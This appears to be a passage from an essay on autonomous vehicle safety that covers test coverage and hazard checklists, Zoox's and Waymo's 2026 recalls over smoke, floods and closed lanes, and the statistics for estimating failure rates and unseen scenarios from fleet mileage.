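*Coverage* is the share of a defined set of conditions or scenarios that engineers have tested. One practitioner in the study wondered whether to define coverage of child pedestrians by their size in the image, their surroundings or something else, and asked, "Have I covered not just enough children, but also enough variety of children?"

Suppose a developer lists 40 conditions, not including fog, tests all of them and reports coverage of 100 per cent. If an engineer then adds fog as a single condition, coverage falls to 40 out of 41, or 98 per cent. If she instead adds fog at five levels of visibility, it falls to 40 out of 45, or 89 per cent. Either addition improves the test plan but lowers the reported coverage, so a company that wants to report high coverage has a reason to keep its list short.

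Zendel and colleagues describe the share of relevant listed hazards that appear in a test set as a measure of completeness. This share measures the test set's coverage of the list but can't detect gaps in the list itself, because a hazard that nobody listed is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. To estimate how many scenarios are still missing, engineers need observations from outside the list, such as the rate at which new scenarios turn up on the road.

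The structure of a list can also limit what people look for. CV-HAZOP follows light from its source to an algorithm, so it leads people to hazards that impair sight. Hollander describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had considered that standing still could be dangerous, and an analysis of the robot's camera would not have revealed the danger, because the robot could have had perfect vision. Hollander thinks such omissions are obvious once discovered, but that nobody can list them all beforehand.

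Structured lists are still worth making because they make omissions easier to find and challenge. In the annotated copy of CV-HAZOP, the rows that combine the position of light sources with a regular spatial pattern contain only the word "MISSING", so a reader can see the gap and suggest evenly spaced street lamps. A collection of a million images has no such row to show that a condition is absent. The 2017 study used its list to identify hazards that none of the five collections contained, and published examples so that others could create the missing images.

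A public list also lets people outside the company object. Zendel and colleagues invite anyone to propose improvements to CV-HAZOP. If many companies adopt the same list, they will share its omissions, but one correction can then help them all. NHTSA could also go through a shared list entry by entry and ask, for example, what the car does when the air is less transparent than expected, instead of relying on Tesla to name the conditions its warning system cannot recognise.

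## Gaps found after deployment and estimates of what remains

Some gaps in a specification become apparent only when a car drives on public roads. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its cars must file a recall report with NHTSA, even if the repair is a software update. Operators of driverless taxis filed several such reports in 2026, including one about smoke, which affects a camera much as fog does. Engineers can use driving records to estimate how much they have missed, as long as future driving resembles past driving.

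### Smoke, floodwater and closed lanes

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox taxi reached a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. The firefighters had not put out any cones. According to Zoox's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Zoox identified no injuries and no other event of this kind. On 15 July it released new software to all 105 affected taxis.

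Zoox says that the update improves an "existing capability" to detect heavy smoke, so someone had already considered smoke, even though this looks like a missing condition. The engineers may have specified that capability only for thinner smoke, which would be a conditions fault, or the software may have failed in smoke it was supposed to handle, which would be a system fault. Zoox left the form's field for the cause blank.

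Two months earlier, on 20 April, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might be unable to cross, slowed down and kept going. Its perception worked, but its rule for responding was faulty, because on faster roads the software could slow down for such water when it should have stopped. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

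As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD, using weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. This leaves the bad rule in place but makes the cars less likely to apply it, provided Waymo can predict where water will collect. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its taxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

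Waymo's largest problem in 2026 was with closed motorway lanes. On 11 and 19 April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone is a system fault. Wrong priorities are a rule fault, because a car programmed to put keeping its distance from a merging lorry above staying out of a closed lane may drive between the cones even if it has recognised all of them.

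Waymo stopped driving on motorways and recalled 3,871 cars. On 16 June it began installing new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Slowing down on weak evidence is also a suitable response for a fog monitor.

| Incident | What the car did | Kind of fault | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke (Zoox) | Entered a fire scene, then braked hard | Conditions or system; Zoox gave no cause | Better detection of heavy smoke |
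| Flood (Waymo) | Detected the water, slowed and kept going | Rule | Narrower ODD until a permanent repair is ready |
| Closed lanes (Waymo) | Entered construction zones | System, rule or both | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speed |

The three recalls exposed gaps in the details, such as how thick the smoke could be or whether slowing down was enough, and none clearly involved a condition nobody had considered. A checklist with a row for "flood" would not have prevented the April incident unless someone had also asked what the car should do after detecting the water. But three recalls are too few to show that this is the usual pattern, and companies probably find it easier to recognise a failure in a condition that already has a name.

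### From an incident to a new requirement

After an incident, a company can restrict where its cars drive within hours, as Waymo did after the flood. Changing the specification takes longer, because engineers must decide how far to generalise from a single event. After the smoke incident, they could write a narrow requirement:

- The car must stop before entering heavy smoke near a fire engine.

Or they could write a broader one:

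- Whatever reduces visibility, the car must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it can detect a stationary vehicle.

Unlike the narrow requirement, the broader one covers smoke from a grass fire that the fire brigade has not yet reached, as well as fog and dust. Engineers can then rebuild the incident in a simulator and vary the smoke's density, the car's speed and the position of the fire engine. In the terms of ISO 21448, this turns an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one. By running the same tests on every later version of the software, they will also notice if the fault returns.

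Waymo's closed-lane recall shows how a repair can fall short. After its cars returned to motorways on 25 June, they entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive, but three more cars entered a construction zone on 9 November, Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports. Two days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its motorways. Waymo then stopped driverless motorway trips in the rest of the country and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

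There were 13 entries before the June repair and 11 after it, but these counts don't show whether the error rate changed, because the published figures don't include the number of motorway miles. If the cars drove ten times as far in the autumn as in the spring, the error rate fell sharply. But the repair clearly did not cover every way of closing a lane. Road crews arrange cones, patrol cars and construction vehicles in many ways, and engineers who train and test mainly on the arrangements from 13 incidents may miss others.

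Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over a collision in May. One of its cars had stopped for a police officer's hand signal, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the traffic cleared, the car drove off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Single-image tests would not have revealed this fault, because the perception component had read the signal correctly. The specification also needed a rule that a stop signal remains in force when the officer is out of sight.

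NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier repair worked. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that had stopped for a school bus and then set off while its red lights were still flashing. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

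### What companies have to report

Companies and regulators can learn from an incident only if somebody records it. Since 2021, NHTSA has required operators to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, but its order leaves out many near misses. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a newspaper article based partly on NHTSA's crash data, found no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to motorway construction. Yet Waymo's recall report lists six cars that drove into construction zones there in April, presumably without hitting anything. The order also leaves out some collisions. NHTSA examined four to which Zoox cars had contributed and noted that Zoox did not have to report one of them.

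Recall reports do include near misses, but only after a company decides it has found a defect. Zoox, however, had to tell NHTSA about the smoke within days because its taxis operate under a special exemption programme. An operator without such an exemption might not have to report a car that braked at the last moment in fog, even though that event is almost as informative as a crash for estimating what the specification has missed.

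The UN's vehicle forum passed broader rules on 24 June 2026, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives the regulation's number as 185. Manufacturers must have a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding and controlling risks. They must also present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. After the cars go on sale, manufacturers must keep monitoring their performance and report the results.

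Autonomous Vehicle International expected the regulation to enter into force about a month after its adoption, though countries normally have six months to object to a new UN vehicle regulation. The publication also says the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. For fog, this standard is better than human eyesight alone because it also covers the choice of speed.

The regulation leaves part of the problem of missing conditions for later. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, a list of future work by the UN's expert group, includes a common vocabulary for describing ODDs among the topics that the first version of the regulation does not address. It also lists in-service monitoring among the parts that need amendment or improvement. Until the group agrees on a vocabulary, different manufacturers' reports about fog will be hard to compare.

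The United States is not a party to the agreement behind Regulation 185. NHTSA aims to finish its own competency standards for automated vehicles before the end of President Trump's current term, according to TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

### What a record without failures proves

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a single failure of some kind. Its failure rate need not be zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. If the true rate is r per mile and each mile carries the same independent risk, the probability of no failures in n miles is

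exp(−rn)

A high rate would make such a clean record very unlikely. The usual upper limit is the rate at which the probability falls to 5 per cent:

exp(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

With 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate is therefore at most about 3/n. (The 3 is the same number as in the formula for visibility, which also describes an exponential decline to 5 per cent.)

Kalra and Paddock applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for RAND, a US research organisation. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet needs

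n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test driving alone before they sell them.

Commercial fleets have since become much larger. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, just short of RAND's figure of 275 million, with about 50 million of them in the latest three months. At that pace, the fleet would cover RAND's figure in less than a year and a half.

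Waymo still has not passed RAND's test, because the test requires zero deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts, because the national death rate also includes people who were blameless or hit by someone else. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. Even if this was the only death in all of Waymo's driving, the upper limit is 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above RAND's 1.09. Deaths are too rare for Waymo's mileage to show whether its cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

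The formula also assumes that the car stays the same, but Waymo has changed its software many times over those 271 million miles. Strictly, each new version starts again at zero miles. Engineers can argue that a small update leaves most of the car's behaviour unchanged, but they have to support that argument with tests and analysis because the mileage can't show it.

### Counting the kinds of event seen only once

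The Good–Turing estimate answers a different question, namely how likely the next event is to be of a kind nobody has recorded before. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The formula is

probability of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all events recorded)

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unusual encounters, such as a mattress on the road or a lorry reversing out of a side street, and engineers sort them into kinds. If 40 kinds occur exactly once, there is about a 0.4 per cent chance (40/10,000) that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind.

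This works because an encounter's kind is missing from the other 9,999 records only if that kind occurred exactly once, which is true for 40 of the 10,000 encounters. If the order of the encounters is random, each was equally likely to have come last, so the last one had about a 0.4 per cent chance of being new. The next one has nearly the same chance.

Unlike the coverage of a checklist, this estimate provides information about kinds that are not on the list, but it does not show how many there are. The 0.4 per cent could consist of 40 unseen kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 4,000 kinds, each with a probability of 1 in a million. Another 50,000 encounters would reveal nearly all of the 40 but only about 195 of the 4,000, and in the second case the chance of meeting a new kind would hardly have fallen.

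The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the events. If they treat every density of fog as a separate kind, more kinds will occur only once and the estimate will rise. It also gives a harmless new kind, such as a hot-air balloon over a field, the same weight as a dangerous one, such as a lorry stopped in a fog bank. Engineers who care about crashes should therefore make a second count of new kinds, limited to events in which the car braked late or chose the wrong path.

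### When the fleet reaches a foggy city

Both estimates assume that the fleet will keep driving in the same mix of conditions. Suppose a company has driven 275 million miles in a dry city without a death and has recorded 10,000 encounters, including 40 kinds that it saw only once. It then expands to a coastal city where 5 per cent of the driving is in fog.

Let the true death rate be 0.5 per 100 million miles in clear air and 50 in fog. In the new city, the rate is

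0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 50 ≈ 3 per 100 million miles

This is almost three times the upper limit of 1.09 that the company calculated. The calculation was correct for the dry city, but the 275 million miles provided no information about fog.

The Good–Turing estimate fails in the same way. If 5 per cent of encounters in the new city occur in fog, and four out of five of those are of kinds the fleet has never met, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is over 4 per cent, ten times the estimate. The company would have the same problem even in the dry city if it had started driving in spring and fog arrived in November.

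A company can use the Good–Turing estimate to detect such a change. In the old city, the company expects about four new kinds in the next 1,000 encounters. If the first 1,000 encounters in the new city include 40 new kinds, the old records are a poor guide to the new roads. The company has to drive in the new city to collect those encounters, so it should put trained drivers in the cars until it knows whether the old records apply there.

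Keeping separate records for each condition also helps. If a company drives 275 million miles, 1 per cent of them in fog, and has no deaths in those 2.75 million foggy miles, the upper limit on its death rate in fog is about 109 per 100 million miles, or 100 times RAND's figure for all driving. If a company doesn't drive in fog, it has no foggy miles to count, so the formula gives no upper limit for fog.

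### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's record supports firmer conclusions about injuries than about deaths, because injuries are much more common. The company compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports that, up to the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 2.34 for human drivers. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the reduction is 95 per cent, or 55 crashes.

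By these two figures, Waymo's cars were in about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, chance could have favoured Waymo. But even if its cars would normally have nine over the same distance, the reduction would still be about 84 per cent.

The human figure is partly an estimate, because people do not report every minor injury crash to the police. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo applies a correction of 32 per cent for this. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly three-quarters instead of 82 per cent. Clubic also notes that the taxis often drive between trips with no passengers who could be injured.

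The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo with human drivers using about 50 million miles of driving from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent for Waymo, close to the company's own result. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

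*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, by journalists at Understanding AI, examines the causes of 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. The review is based on Waymo's reports, so it depends on the company's descriptions. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in most of the rest another road user also made the main mistake. When Waymo's cars did contribute to a crash, they had usually been too cautious.

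Some of the worst mistakes happened when a car left its ODD. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although it was not approved for motorways. It stopped in the right-hand lane. A little over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 m) onto the road below. The car had detected that it was outside its ODD and had stopped, but a motorway lane is not a safe place to stop. The requirement to reach a safe state outside the ODD therefore needs its own list of conditions.

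### Whether a low crash rate is enough

Supporters of deployment can use these figures to argue that an incomplete specification is acceptable if the car causes less harm than the drivers it replaces. By Waymo's estimate, its cars have been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. A company that had waited for a complete specification would have prevented none of them. Unlike a checklist, a crash rate also includes the effects of conditions nobody listed, as long as the cars have encountered them. If fog in San Francisco had caused many Waymo crashes, the figures would include them even if nobody had thought of fog.

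Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to relying on such totals. He says that dashboards of overall safety figures can serve as public relations and play down rare situations, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). He gave a reason to focus on these situations in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). If the remaining surprises are very numerous and each is very rare, a company that fixes faults one at a time as driving reveals them may never make its cars safe enough. This corresponds to the Good–Turing example with 4,000 unseen kinds. Koopman concludes that a car must be able to recognise an unfamiliar situation and remain safe in it.

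Waymo's closed-lane incidents support part of his argument. Seven cars made much the same mistake on one day, since they all ran the same kind of software. When human drivers misread cones, they usually do so one at a time. A gap in the specification can thus stay invisible in the crash rate for years and then affect many cars on the same foggy morning. (Shared software also has a benefit, because a company can repair every car within days.)

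The crash figures provide almost no evidence about these incidents. Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, and none of the eleven autumn entries caused a collision. Including them would slightly lower the crash rate by adding miles but no crashes. California nevertheless called the cars an "imminent hazard", because construction zones contain workers and machinery. It closed motorways to them but let them continue on city streets, where the Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that their crash rate was falling. This is reasonable, because a good crash record justifies driving only in the conditions it covers, and conditions that are rare in or absent from the record need separate evidence.

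For fog, mileage can provide some of that evidence. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year. If 1 per cent of those were in fog, it would drive two million foggy miles a year. About 0.8 million foggy miles without an injury crash would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its injury rate in fog is below the human rate for all weather. Waymo would take about five months to drive that far in fog.

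To show the same for deaths, it would need 275 million miles in fog, which would take 137 years. Even if the death rate per mile for human drivers doubles in fog, showing that the cars match it would take almost 70 years. A company that wants to show that its cars won't kill people in fog therefore has to rely mainly on its specification and on tests of their detection distance and fog monitor.
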